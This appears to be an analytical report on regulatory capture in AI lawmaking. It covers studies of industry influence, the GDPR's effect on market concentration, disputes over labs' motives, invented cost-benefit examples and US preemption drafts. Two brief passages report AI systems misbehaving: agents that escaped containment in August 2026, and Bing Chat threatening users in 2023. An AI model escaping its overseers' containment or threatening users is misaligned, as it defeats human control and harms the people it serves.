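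The two claims don't strictly contradict each other. A company can act on an uncertain test result and change its policy a month later, while a legislature may take years to correct a bad test written into a statute. But companies can always argue that the science is too new, because each new generation of models needs new tests. A legislator who hears this argument should ask what evidence would show that the science is mature enough, and when the company expects to have it.

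Yew and Judge do not claim that these techniques fail to protect people. Their evidence is mostly the companies' own statements, which show that companies use safety work to argue for lighter rules but can't show that the laws would otherwise have been stricter. Three states have since made safety plans compulsory, so the voluntary policies did not prevent legislation. The policies may still have influenced its content, because the state laws largely require companies to publish and follow plans they write themselves.

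Google responded to an early draft of the EU's AI Act by asking lawmakers to exclude open-source software, which anyone can download and modify. The final Act exempts open-source AI systems unless they fall into certain regulated categories. This match between request and law is better evidence of company influence than a general statement about innovation. But many researchers and non-profit groups also wanted an exemption, and lawmakers may have agreed with them, so we can't tell from Google's request alone whether the company influenced the Act.

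### Capture in the news

Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab tried to catalog all of these methods and identified 27 "capture mechanisms" in five categories. One category, direct influence on policy, includes lobbying, private meetings, political donations and economic threats. Another, conflicting involvement, includes the "revolving door", through which people move between government and the companies it regulates. The other three cover the use of market power, the evasion of laws, and influence over research and public debate.

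They found the 249 cases by looking for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Two researchers read each article separately, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Before the discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one in common for another 44, and none in common for the remaining 35. The final labels therefore depend heavily on judgment.

The figures also depend on which articles the researchers read. Twenty-five came from a collection that AI Accountability Lab describes as deliberately made up of stories about regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from a systematic search. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second, and the revolving door in 24 percent and 5 percent. The researchers say they are not trying to measure the extent of capture or its effect on regulation.

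Some of the mechanisms wouldn't count as capture under Wei and colleagues' two-part definition. A company that ignores copyright law is breaking a rule rather than shaping it, yet this kind of evasion was the most frequent category apart from efforts to frame the debate. A government's adoption of the industry's framing may not count either, because a minister may say that regulation slows innovation because she believes it, and she may be correct.

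The researchers found ten prominent revolving-door cases, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, an official owned part of a company while in office. They also mention Cédric O, France's former secretary of state for digital affairs, who became a shareholder in and adviser to the French AI company Mistral. Such cases don't prove that anyone made a bad decision, but they can help investigators decide whose decisions to examine.

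About half of the articles contained an argument that the researchers thought served to justify capture. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Both are arguments for less regulation, so they fit the experts' fear of weak rules better than the fear of entry barriers. However, none of the 27 mechanisms specifically covers asking for a strict rule to shut out rivals, so the researchers were less likely to record that tactic.

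### What companies tell federal agencies

Before a US federal agency issues a rule, it generally has to publish a draft, invite public comments and consider them. A company could try to exploit this by overwhelming officials with technical material that only the industry can produce. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this information capture.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, checked whether companies were doing this. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Removing duplicates, very short submissions and mass mailings left 2,664. Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments. The researchers used language models to extract the sources each comment cited and checked samples of the results by hand.

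Businesses cited fewer sources than every other type of commenter except individuals. For a comment of typical length, the results imply about 4 citations from a business, between 6 and 7 from a trade association, and more than 9 from a university or a civil society group. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, and Tran and colleagues suspect that companies describe their experience and leave the legal argument to their associations.

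Companies were not unusual in citing their own work, either. More than half of all commenters that represented organizations did so at least once, and just 38 of these 779 organizations accounted for over half of such citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 percent for universities. Tran and colleagues present this last comparison as a lead for further study.

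One study of citations in public comments concludes that there is little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. That is a fair reading of the citations, but a company's advantage may lie in information it doesn't need to cite. If a developer tells an agency that a proposed test would take its engineers six months, or that its newest model fails the test, it supplies information that nobody else has, and the study would record no citation. The companies' low citation numbers are more awkward for those companies that call for evidence-based policy, since they offered officials less outside evidence than their critics did.

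Tran and colleagues also had no data on what the agencies did with the comments, and many of the proposals have not yet led to a rule. They describe earlier research on other subjects, which found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters have disproportionate influence on final rules. But a 2026 study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of the times agencies referred to comments, they did not change the binding text. An agency may answer a company's objections at length mainly to protect itself in court, so counting replies could exaggerate the company's influence.

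### When a rule favors large firms anyway

A rise in the largest companies' market share after a law comes into force does not prove that they wrote the law. Their share can also rise under a law they opposed, because compliance can burden smaller competitors more. If compliance costs every company $2 million a year, a firm with $1 billion in revenue spends 0.2 percent of it on compliance and a firm with $10 million spends 20 percent.

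The economist Sam Peltzman argues that regulation can favor large firms over small ones even when it may be worth having overall. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes two of his examples. Drug companies must prove to the US government that new medicines are safe and effective, which large firms can afford much more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the market.

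The best measurements come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and restricts what companies may do with personal data. Most websites use outside suppliers, which often handle personal data, for jobs such as showing advertisements and counting visitors. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the suppliers used by more than 27,000 leading websites. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep large suppliers than small ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent.

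The measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares, so it rises when business moves from small suppliers to large ones. Most of the increase came from suppliers owned by Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and halved the number of new ones.

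Google and Facebook had lobbied to soften the GDPR while the EU was writing it, so their larger market share afterward is poor evidence that they designed it. Websites may have trusted well-known suppliers to follow the new rules, or found it easier to check a few suppliers than many. A legislator who sees concentration rise after an AI law should consider such explanations before she accuses anybody of capture. She should still count the damage to competition against the law, whatever caused it. But these studies don't estimate what the added privacy was worth to the public, so they don't show whether the GDPR did more good than harm.

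### The dispute over the laboratories' motives

The companies that warn most loudly about AI are also building it, and critics accuse them of seeking regulation that would benefit them. *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 2023 essay by the investor Marc Andreessen, applied Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists to AI. It cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and company executives who would profit from a government-protected cartel as the bootleggers. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture based on fear. He mainly blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

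This suspicion has a reasonable economic basis. A leading laboratory already employs people to test its models and write safety plans, so a law that requires both costs it little extra. A new competitor would have to hire those people before it had any revenue. Strict duties could also be especially hard on companies that release open models, because they can't control how others use a model after downloading it. Public fear of AI also makes such a law easier to pass.

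Amodei replied in a public statement later that month, pointing out that Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, which places its heavier duties only on companies above a revenue threshold. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would harm the company.

The revenue threshold is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, since a company that wanted to burden small rivals would not normally ask lawmakers to spare them. The point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic could want many start-ups that pay to build products on its Claude models but few that train competing models and take customers away.

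Neither answer addresses the opposite suspicion, that a company supports a mild law to avoid a stricter one. Anthropic's draft bill drew that suspicion, so some critics accuse Anthropic of wanting too much regulation and others of wanting too little. Neither accusation disproves the other, because the company could have mixed motives, or seek strict rules on one subject and lenient rules on another.

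In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. As with its support for the states' framework, the motive could be safety or commercial advantage, and the public statement would be the same either way. Evidence of the motive would have to come from what the company did when the two conflicted, for example whether it still supported a national law that left stricter state laws in force.

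Anthropic's accusers also have financial interests. Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups, which would have lower costs with fewer rules. If a financial interest were enough to discredit Anthropic's case for regulation, it would also discredit Andreessen's case against it.

Supporters and opponents of stricter AI rules have both put money into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political group that favors lighter rules and a single national standard, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, so Brockman was personally funding opposition to state AI laws the year before his company asked for mandatory national ones. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The sum Leading the Future reported is about six times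 Anthropic's donation, though neither figure is a side's total spending.

Donations like these are good evidence of what companies and investors want, because they cost more than a press release, but poor evidence of what the money achieved. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's frontier AI law and was running for Congress. Defeating him might have deterred other legislators from sponsoring similar bills, though it would not have repealed the New York law. Nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to introduce, or say how many of them would have done more good than harm.

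## What capture does to each test

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) distinguish two degrees of capture, which can help a legislator start to decide how to vote on a bill that AI companies influenced. Under weak capture, special interests make a regulation less useful, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the damage is so great that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency. Carpenter and Moss wanted to correct the habit, common among scholars and politicians, of treating any sign of capture as a reason to abolish the rules.

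In *Conclusion*, the book's last chapter, Moss and Carpenter define capture as strong if B − K − C falls below a cutoff, η, and weak otherwise. B is the regulation's benefits, K is its costs, and C is the loss that capture causes by reducing the benefits or adding to the costs. If the alternative is no regulation, η is zero.

In the invented bill, with amounts again in millions of dollars a year, the safety plan, audits and penalties are together worth +70 (B − K). The licence that the established firms wanted subtracts 25 (C), which leaves +45. The capture is weak because C is less than B − K, and it would still be weak if the licence cost the public 69.

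The formula is therefore a version of the package test and has the same weakness. If companies know that a legislator will vote for any bill with a positive total, they can add clauses until the total is barely above zero. C is a single figure for the whole regulation, so she can't use it to work out which clause causes the loss, who bears it, or whether she could get the +70 version instead. Carpenter and Moss say that reducing weak capture would be better for everyone. But their distinction helps her decide whether to abolish a regulation, and most legislators are deciding whether to amend one.

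Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. Their evidence comes mostly from case studies of established American agencies, such as the one that inspects mines, so it is only a loose guide to new AI laws. They also set a high standard for calling something capture. An accuser should give an account of the public interest that others could refute, and show that policy moved away from it, that the industry intended this shift, and that the industry did enough to have plausibly caused much of it. They accept that researchers who follow this standard may miss some real cases.

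A legislator with a vote next week can rarely prove that much, but she can still allow for the risk of capture, because industry influence changes how far she should trust each test's result.

### Which measures the companies support

Suppose 20 out of 100 measures under discussion would harm the public. The AI companies support 90 percent of the harmful ones, which protect them from rivals or stricter rules, and 30 percent of the good ones. That makes 18 harmful measures and 24 good ones. If the legislator knows only that the companies support a measure, the chance that it is harmful is 18 in 42, or 43 percent, compared with 20 percent for a measure she knows nothing about.

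These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on why the bad measures are bad. If most of them were pointless paperwork that the companies had to pay for, the companies might support only 2 of the 20. The chance that a measure they supported was harmful would then be 2 in 26, or 8 percent, and their support would be reassuring. The legislator needs to work out what a measure does for a company before she treats the company's support as a warning.

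Even if 43 percent of the measures the companies support are harmful, more than half are good, so it would be better to check them more carefully than to reject them all. Suppose an independent analyst judges measures correctly 80 percent of the time. If she approves a measure that the companies support, the chance that it is harmful falls from 43 percent to about 16 percent. If a second analyst, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, also approves it, the chance falls below 5 percent. For an ordinary measure, one approval is enough to lower the chance to about 6 percent, so on these figures company support is a reason to ask for one more independent study.

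Under the package test, she has no reason to ask for it. If a bill contains five measures that the companies support, and each has an independent 43 percent chance of being harmful, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one is harmful, though the bill may still do more good than harm overall.

Looking at who gains from a measure, instead of who supports it, would reveal little about capture. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation redistributes income, so anybody who looks for winners is almost certain to find some.

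### Estimates that depend on the companies

The legislator's analysis of the invented bill assumes that audits and penalties together bring a benefit of 90. Suppose the companies choose and pay their own auditors, and lenient auditors get more of the work. If this halves the joint benefit to 45, the bill's total benefits fall from 130 to 85, which equals its costs. The bill then has no net benefit, although the analysis still shows +45.

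The problem may go undetected for years, because auditors are the ones who would notice it. A clean report can mean that a developer is careful or that its auditor didn't look very hard.

All four tests go wrong if the estimates are wrong, but an analyst who goes through the measures one by one is more likely to notice. She can ask how far each doubtful figure would have to fall before her advice changed. The full bill stops being worthwhile when the joint benefit of audits and penalties falls to 45, and the pair, which costs 40, stops being worthwhile when that benefit falls below 40. She can then ask people who have worked with auditors whether a fall of that size is likely. If the legislature removed the licence, the bill would still be worth +25 with the joint benefit at 45, so keeping a harmful clause uses up the margin that protects the public when an estimate turns out to be too high.

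In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball proposes a real package that depends on such an estimate. Developers could choose to have a government-authorized private body certify that they meet a heightened standard of care. In exchange, the law would protect them from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse their models. The public would definitely lose some of its right to sue, but its gain would depend on how strict the certifiers were. Ball wants several certifiers to compete and includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, Winter and Bullock (2026) point out that his plan also needs a competent and well-funded government office to supervise the certifiers.

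Relying on the industry's information is sometimes reasonable. Moss and Carpenter describe work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on subjects so complex that regulators have to learn about them from the companies. Even regulators who want only to serve the public may then make decisions that favor the industry, but McCarty argues that the public can sometimes still be better off than if the government banned the activity or left it alone. A company's estimate is therefore useful as long as the legislator knows where it came from and which way it is likely to be wrong.

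### Measures missing from the bill

Suppose an earlier draft of the invented bill also required developers to report dangerous incidents, with a yearly benefit of 40 and a yearly cost of 10, but lobbyists persuaded the sponsors to remove this requirement. The public loses 30 a year, more than the 25 it loses from the licence. The legislator would not discover this loss even by testing all 16 combinations of the four remaining measures.

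The best-feasible test can reveal the loss only if somebody proposes a version of the bill that includes incident reports as an alternative. The legislator can look for missing measures in earlier drafts, the laws of other places and lists by outsiders. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* lists 15 measures, including registration of powerful models, incident reports and records of how a developer would shut a model down. In February 2025, Casper and his co-authors judged that the European Union had adopted at least part of 14 of them, while the US federal government had only one in place, an AI safety institute. For each missing measure, the legislator can run the with-and-without test in reverse and ask whether adding it would improve the bill.

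Sponsors may have left a measure out because it was a bad idea, so a gap is not evidence of lobbying. But someone should have to explain the omission. Moss and Carpenter discuss a reform proposed by Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz, under which OIRA, which reviews agencies' rules, would also review their failures to act.

Removing one measure can also make another good measure look bad. Suppose the lobbyists get the penalties removed. The audits then fail the with-and-without test, even though they added 55 a year to the original bill, and the companies can campaign against them with an accurate cost-benefit analysis. Before dropping a measure that fails, the legislator should find out what used to accompany it.

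### The laws a bill displaces

Compared with no law, the invented bill is worth +45. If it also overrides state laws worth +50 on the same scale, the public ends up 5 worse off. In Moss and Carpenter's formula, η is now 50 instead of zero, so capture that looked weak now counts as strong, although the licence does no more harm than before. Without the licence, the bill would be worth +70 and beat the state laws by 20.

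Carpenter and Moss include overriding state laws among the ways regulators have weakened regulation. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the national banks and savings institutions they supervised, a loss that would not show up in a count of the federal rules in force.

A sponsor could answer that the state laws might not last, because courts could strike them down or a later Congress could override them and put nothing in their place. The legislator should then multiply the 50 by the chance that the laws would survive. On these figures, the bill does better than the state laws if that chance is below 90 percent.

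She can also test the overriding clause separately. Suppose the federal and state duties overlap so much that having both would be worth only 60. The clause still leaves the public 15 worse off, because without it the total would be 60 instead of 45. Its sponsors would have to show that the federal duties couldn't pass without it.

The baseline should also include laws states have not yet written. Winter and Bullock note that Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023. They conclude that if Congress broadly overrode state AI laws, it would be unlikely to reverse that decision or pass a substantial AI law of its own soon afterward. But a critic can make almost any bill look bad by comparing it with excellent state laws that nobody has introduced, so both sides should have to name the laws they have in mind and say how likely they are to pass.

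### Whether to wait for a better bill

Suppose the licence's supporters can block any bill this year that leaves it out. The legislator can accept the bill with the licence, worth +45, or reject it and try later to pass the version without it, worth +70. If failure would mean no law, rejecting the bill has the higher expected value only if the chance of passing the better version is above 45/70, or about 64 percent.

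That figure leaves out delay. Suppose the decision matters for ten years, after which the technology will have changed so much that the legislature has to start again. Accepting the bill brings 450 over that time. If the better bill takes two years to pass, it brings 70 a year for the remaining eight, or 560, so the chance of winning it has to be above 80 percent to justify waiting. If it takes four years, it brings only 420, and waiting is a mistake even if success is certain.

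Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, used this kind of reasoning to defend New York's RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. Critics had complained that some of the bill's terms were vague, that the state would struggle to enforce it, and that its penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones. Salib replied that such objections apply to practically every law. He argued that it makes sense to reject a bill and demand a better one only if the critic can describe the better bill and has some reason to expect it to be on offer. In the invented example, the critic has to defend both the 70 and the 64 percent.

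California's experience since then partly supports each side. The governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and SB 53 was in force by January 2026, so rejecting a bill doesn't always mean a long wait for another. But SB 53 is mainly a transparency law, so it is the better version hoped for by people who thought SB 1047 too strict, but not by those who thought it too weak.

The figures so far also assume that the licence is permanent. If the legislature has an even chance of repealing it after two years, the bill is worth 550 on average, which makes accepting it more attractive. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect, which is a reason not to count on repeal.

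The licence may also make the law worse over time. It transfers 40 a year from rivals and customers to the established firms, which can spend part of that on weakening the other measures. Suppose this lowers the bill's value by 5 every year, from 45 in the first year to zero in the tenth. The bill is then worth 225 in total, and waiting for the better one is worthwhile if the chance of winning it is above 40 percent.

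| If the legislator accepts the bill now | If she rejects it | Chance of the better bill needed to justify rejection |
|---|---|---|
| It is worth 45 every year | The better bill could pass at once | 64% |
| It is worth 45 every year | The better bill could pass in two years | 80% |
| She has an even chance of repealing the licence after two years | The better bill could pass in two years | 98% |
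| Its value falls by 5 every year | The better bill could pass in two years | 40% |

It is hard to know which row describes a real bill. In 1992, the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large firms stopped asking for changes to federal limits on workplace cotton dust once they had paid to comply, presumably because the expense kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule could also have lasted because the public liked it, or because American institutions make any policy hard to change. Neither explanation involves capture, but a bad clause could last a long time under either one too.

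A clause can also become more harmful without any lobbying. Ball notes that if a law defines a frontier model by a fixed threshold, the definition will cover many more models as the technology advances, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. But waiting carries a similar risk, because the established firms may grow richer and more influential while there is no law, making the better bill harder to win. The licence is a reason to wait only if it would strengthen those firms faster than having no law would.

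Part of the difficulty is that nobody can promise a better bill. LawAI (2026) suggests an "automatability trigger", which would let a legislature pass a safety rule now but delay its effect until AI can do the compliance work cheaply. In its example, the rule would take effect once an automated system could check whether a model was covered, with few errors and for no more than $10,000. This would give opponents of early regulation their delay while giving supporters an enacted law instead of a promise. The price limit would also keep compliance from becoming a barrier to small firms. But a government official has to decide when such a system exists, and LawAI admits that an administration opposed to regulation could delay that decision.

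### When demands for proof block every rule

A legislator who suspected industry influence and demanded proof that every measure was worth its cost would depend on the companies for most of the evidence. The companies can withhold information about how often their models misbehave and exaggerate what a new duty would cost them.

In the invented bill, audits add 85 in benefits if penalties are also in place, and they cost 30. If the companies claim that audits would cost 90, and nobody else has the figures, the audits fail the with-and-without test. Under the stand-alone test, the companies don't need to exaggerate, because audits and penalties both fail it on the true figures.

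*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* describes how the demand for proof can become circular. When companies aren't required to investigate and record dangers, there is little evidence of those dangers, and opponents of regulation then cite the lack of evidence as a reason not to require anything. For example, Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023. Casper and his co-authors also quote legal advice that warns companies about putting hazards in writing, because an opposing party could use the documents in court.

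Waiting for harm to appear before regulating is risky if the harm could be enormous. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues believe this record led engineers to neglect warnings.

Casper and colleagues propose requiring different amounts of evidence for different rules. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their AI systems, while process regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They think poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. All 15 measures on their list are process rules.

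The people they criticize also have a reasonable case. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, and they also wanted incident reports and more testing of models. A mistaken ban can hold back useful technology for years. The investor Martin Casado argues that policymakers should first understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think probabilities for the most extreme risks are meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them with. None of this is an argument against reporting requirements. The two sides mostly disagree about how soon to impose heavier duties.

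Casper and colleagues respond to the complaint that the measures on their list are burdensome by arguing that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. That is convincing for the leading developers but not for newcomers, so process rules can also be entry barriers. Process rules are also a very broad category, which includes both filling in a registration form and paying for an outside audit.

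The other objection is that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that, if this happens, it will be because the information from process rules persuaded lawmakers to act. This reply assumes the information is accurate. According to LawAI, companies commonly submit inaccurate or outdated data under reporting rules, and agencies often lack the resources to hold them accountable. In August 2026, after several AI companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped containment, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold called for mandatory incident reports backed by the power to investigate.

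### Cheap measures that keep options open

Winter and Bullock also want governments to begin by gathering information, but for a different reason. They think nobody can predict what advanced AI systems will do, and it takes years to build a government office able to regulate them. So they want governments to avoid heavy rules for now and prepare to regulate well if the need becomes clear. They recommend reporting duties, whistleblower protections, government testing of models, better pay for technical staff and help in protecting models from theft, with audits added once the reporting duties are in place.

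The value of such measures is easy to miss. Suppose a restriction on releasing certain models would cost 35 a year. There is a 30 percent chance that the models are dangerous, in which case the restriction brings a benefit of 100, and otherwise it brings none. The average benefit is 30, so the restriction is not worth imposing. But suppose a reporting duty that costs 2 a year would reveal whether the models are dangerous. The legislature could then impose the restriction only if they were, for a gain of 65 in 30 percent of cases, or 19.5 on average. After the cost of the reports, the public is 17.5 better off.

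The reporting duty fails the stand-alone test, because reports alone prevent no accidents and cost 2. It also fails the with-and-without test unless the analyst counts decisions the legislature has not made yet. So a legislator who applies either test mechanically will reject the measures that would provide evidence on whether stricter ones are needed.

Capture can destroy this value, because an option is worth paying for only if someone will be able to use it. If lobbyists could block the restriction nine times out of ten whatever the reports revealed, the average gain would fall to 1.95, which is less than the reports cost. A reader of Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, similarly said that the harder problem is deciding when to use the option. Another reader doubted that the government could build independent expertise at all, because the Supreme Court had ruled in June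 2026 that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will.

Libertarians object that a government with more power to regulate will find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock answer that most of their measures only gather information or build expertise, and that elected officials should supervise the agencies. They left out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them. Their answer works less well for their proposal to let an agency decide which developers count as frontier developers and update the definition as the technology changes, because companies can lobby the agency to change a definition that is easy to change. They do have a good reason for wanting a flexible definition. SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have been out of date within months, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final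 training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

People who want strict rules immediately have the opposite complaint, that preparation is not enough. Bullock replies that preparation would still be better than the present situation, and that they can support it while arguing for more. This is true unless a mild law reduces the chance of a strict one. A company might support reporting duties for that reason, so the legislator has to include the effect on later laws when estimating the mild law's value.

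### Packages that remove rules

Legislators can apply the same tests to bills that repeal rules. Suppose the invented bill is now in force and worth +45, and a new bill would repeal both the licence and the safety plan. Audits and penalties would remain, worth 90 − 40 = +50. The repeal bill passes the package test because the public gains 5. But the public would gain 25 if only the licence were repealed, and the companies have used that popular repeal to get rid of a safety plan worth 20.

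The list of proposed repeals may also omit the most useful one. If the established firms choose the list, they may propose repealing the safety plan, audits and penalties, but keep the licence that protects them from rivals. The public would then be left with a law worth −25. A legislator who examined only the proposed repeals would not learn that the licence was the one measure to remove.

Estimates of a repeal's effects are also likely to be lopsided, because companies can easily say how much it would save them, but nobody can say exactly how much protection it would remove. To be consistent, a legislator who demands firm proof that each safety duty works must demand equally firm proof that each repeal is safe.

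Moss and Carpenter think industry pressure to reduce regulation is probably now considerably more common than pressure to expand it. Carpenter and Moss suggest this is because companies can easily unite behind lower costs for everyone, while an entry barrier helps some of them and hurts others. They apply the same standard of proof to capture whether it reduces or expands regulation, so a company's gain from a repeal is not enough to show that it captured the legislature. They also think deregulation by an elected legislature is less likely to be capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters have more control over the legislature.

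If an agency has become so weak that its rules do more harm than good, repealing the rules may leave the original danger in place. Moss and Carpenter describe two governments that replaced the agency instead. The United States replaced its offshore drilling regulator after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and France replaced its medicines regulator after a scandal over the drug Mediator.

Repeal can still be the right remedy when a rule mainly keeps rivals out. Carpenter and Moss say the federal board that controlled entry to the airline industry probably comes closest to meeting their standard for capture, although even there they find the industry's own part hard to prove. Winter and Bullock opposed a 2025 proposal to suspend state AI laws before Congress had written any of its own, but they cite the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 as a model for overriding state laws when Congress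 has decided that a subject needs no regulation.

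## Bargains that tie safety measures to other provisions

The licence stayed in the invented bill because its supporters could block any version that left it out. Clauses in real bills often survive through vote trading, in which a legislator votes for something she dislikes in return for a colleague's vote for something she wants. Such promises are hard to enforce if the votes happen on different days, because whoever gets her clause first can break her word. Putting both clauses in one bill solves this, because neither can become law without the other. Legislators also bundle clauses because time for debate is scarce, and because a clause that could not pass alone may pass in a bill Congress has to enact, such as the yearly defense bill.

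Vote trading can benefit the public. A majority vote records how many legislators favor a clause but not how much it matters to them. If one district would gain 10 from a clause and two others would each lose 1, the clause fails by two votes to one, although the three districts together would gain 8. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that trading lets people who care a great deal about a measure overcome a majority that barely objects. Trades become a problem when they harm people who took no part in them.

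### A case in which every trade helps its makers and everyone loses

In 1973, the political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams described a paradox of vote trading, in which each trade benefits the legislators who make it, but the trades together leave every legislator worse off. The following invented example shows how this can happen.

Ana, Ben and Carla each represent a district, and each sponsors two clauses. For each clause, the sponsor's district gains 3, one of the other districts loses 1 and the third loses 3. Without trading, every clause fails by two votes to one. Ben's district loses only 1 from one of Ana's clauses, and Ana's loses only 1 from one of Ben's, so they agree to vote for both. Their districts each gain 3 and lose 1, while Carla's loses 3 on each clause. Ana and Ben then each make the same kind of trade with Carla.

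| Trade | Ana's district | Ben's district | Carla's district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | +2 | +2 | −6 |
| Ana and Carla | +2 | −6 | +2 |
| Ben and Carla | −6 | +2 | +2 |
| All three trades | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Ana can't avoid a loss by refusing to trade, because Ben and Carla would still trade with each other and her district would lose 6 instead of 2.

If the leadership put all six clauses in one bill, all three legislators would vote against it, so a package vote would prevent the paradox. But a bill with only the two clauses that Ana and Ben traded would pass by two votes to one, although the districts together would lose 2. A package vote therefore protects people only if their representatives can defeat the package. Riker and Brams proved that the paradox is possible, but their proof doesn't show how often it happens. In the bargain over federal AI rules, the obvious people without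 a vote are the state legislators whose laws Congress would override. Their constituents have representatives in Congress, but those representatives did not write the state laws and may value them less.

### From a moratorium to a trade

The sponsors of the first serious attempt to block state AI laws offered the states' defenders almost nothing in return. In 2025, they put a 10-year moratorium on such laws into a large budget bill. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Senators voted on the moratorium separately from the rest of the package, in effect applying the with-and-without test. The count probably exaggerates the opposition, because legislators who expect to lose often join the majority.

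Supporters then tried to put the moratorium in the defense bill and failed again. In December 2025, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that he wasn't against overriding state laws, but that they "can't simply be replaced with nothing" (Broadband Breakfast, *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks*, 2025). That month President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.

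In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The same month, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft that offered more in exchange for preempting state laws. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes how she combined preemption with two existing bipartisan bills. The Kids Online Safety Act would make online platforms protect users under 17, and the NO FAKES Act would make AI companies liable for using a person's voice or likeness without permission. Her draft would preempt state laws only where they conflicted with the federal law.

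Child protection is popular, so adding it to a bill could win votes for preempting state regulation of AI developers. But neither measure makes the other work better, because a platform can protect children whether or not states regulate those developers. The case for combining them depends on whether Congress would pass them separately.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, accepted binding duties for AI companies, and Trahan, who had long favored more oversight, accepted a broad override of state laws.

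The duties would apply to developers that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, Broadband Breakfast reported, and could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation. The draft also authorized $100 million a year for three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that would oversee the auditors. For the same three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but they could still regulate how people used the models and apply general laws, such as those on privacy and civil rights.

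Only a few of the draft's 45 sections dealt with severe risks. Others covered AI lessons in schools, research computing, fraud and labor statistics. One would make companies report when AI was a "substantial factor" in mass layoffs, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft took text from several existing bipartisan bills. Including each bill's text might win over that bill's supporters, but it also gave more people something to object to.

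Supporters emphasized the drawbacks of having many different rules. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would put America behind China, according to a statement carried by MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, also supported the draft.

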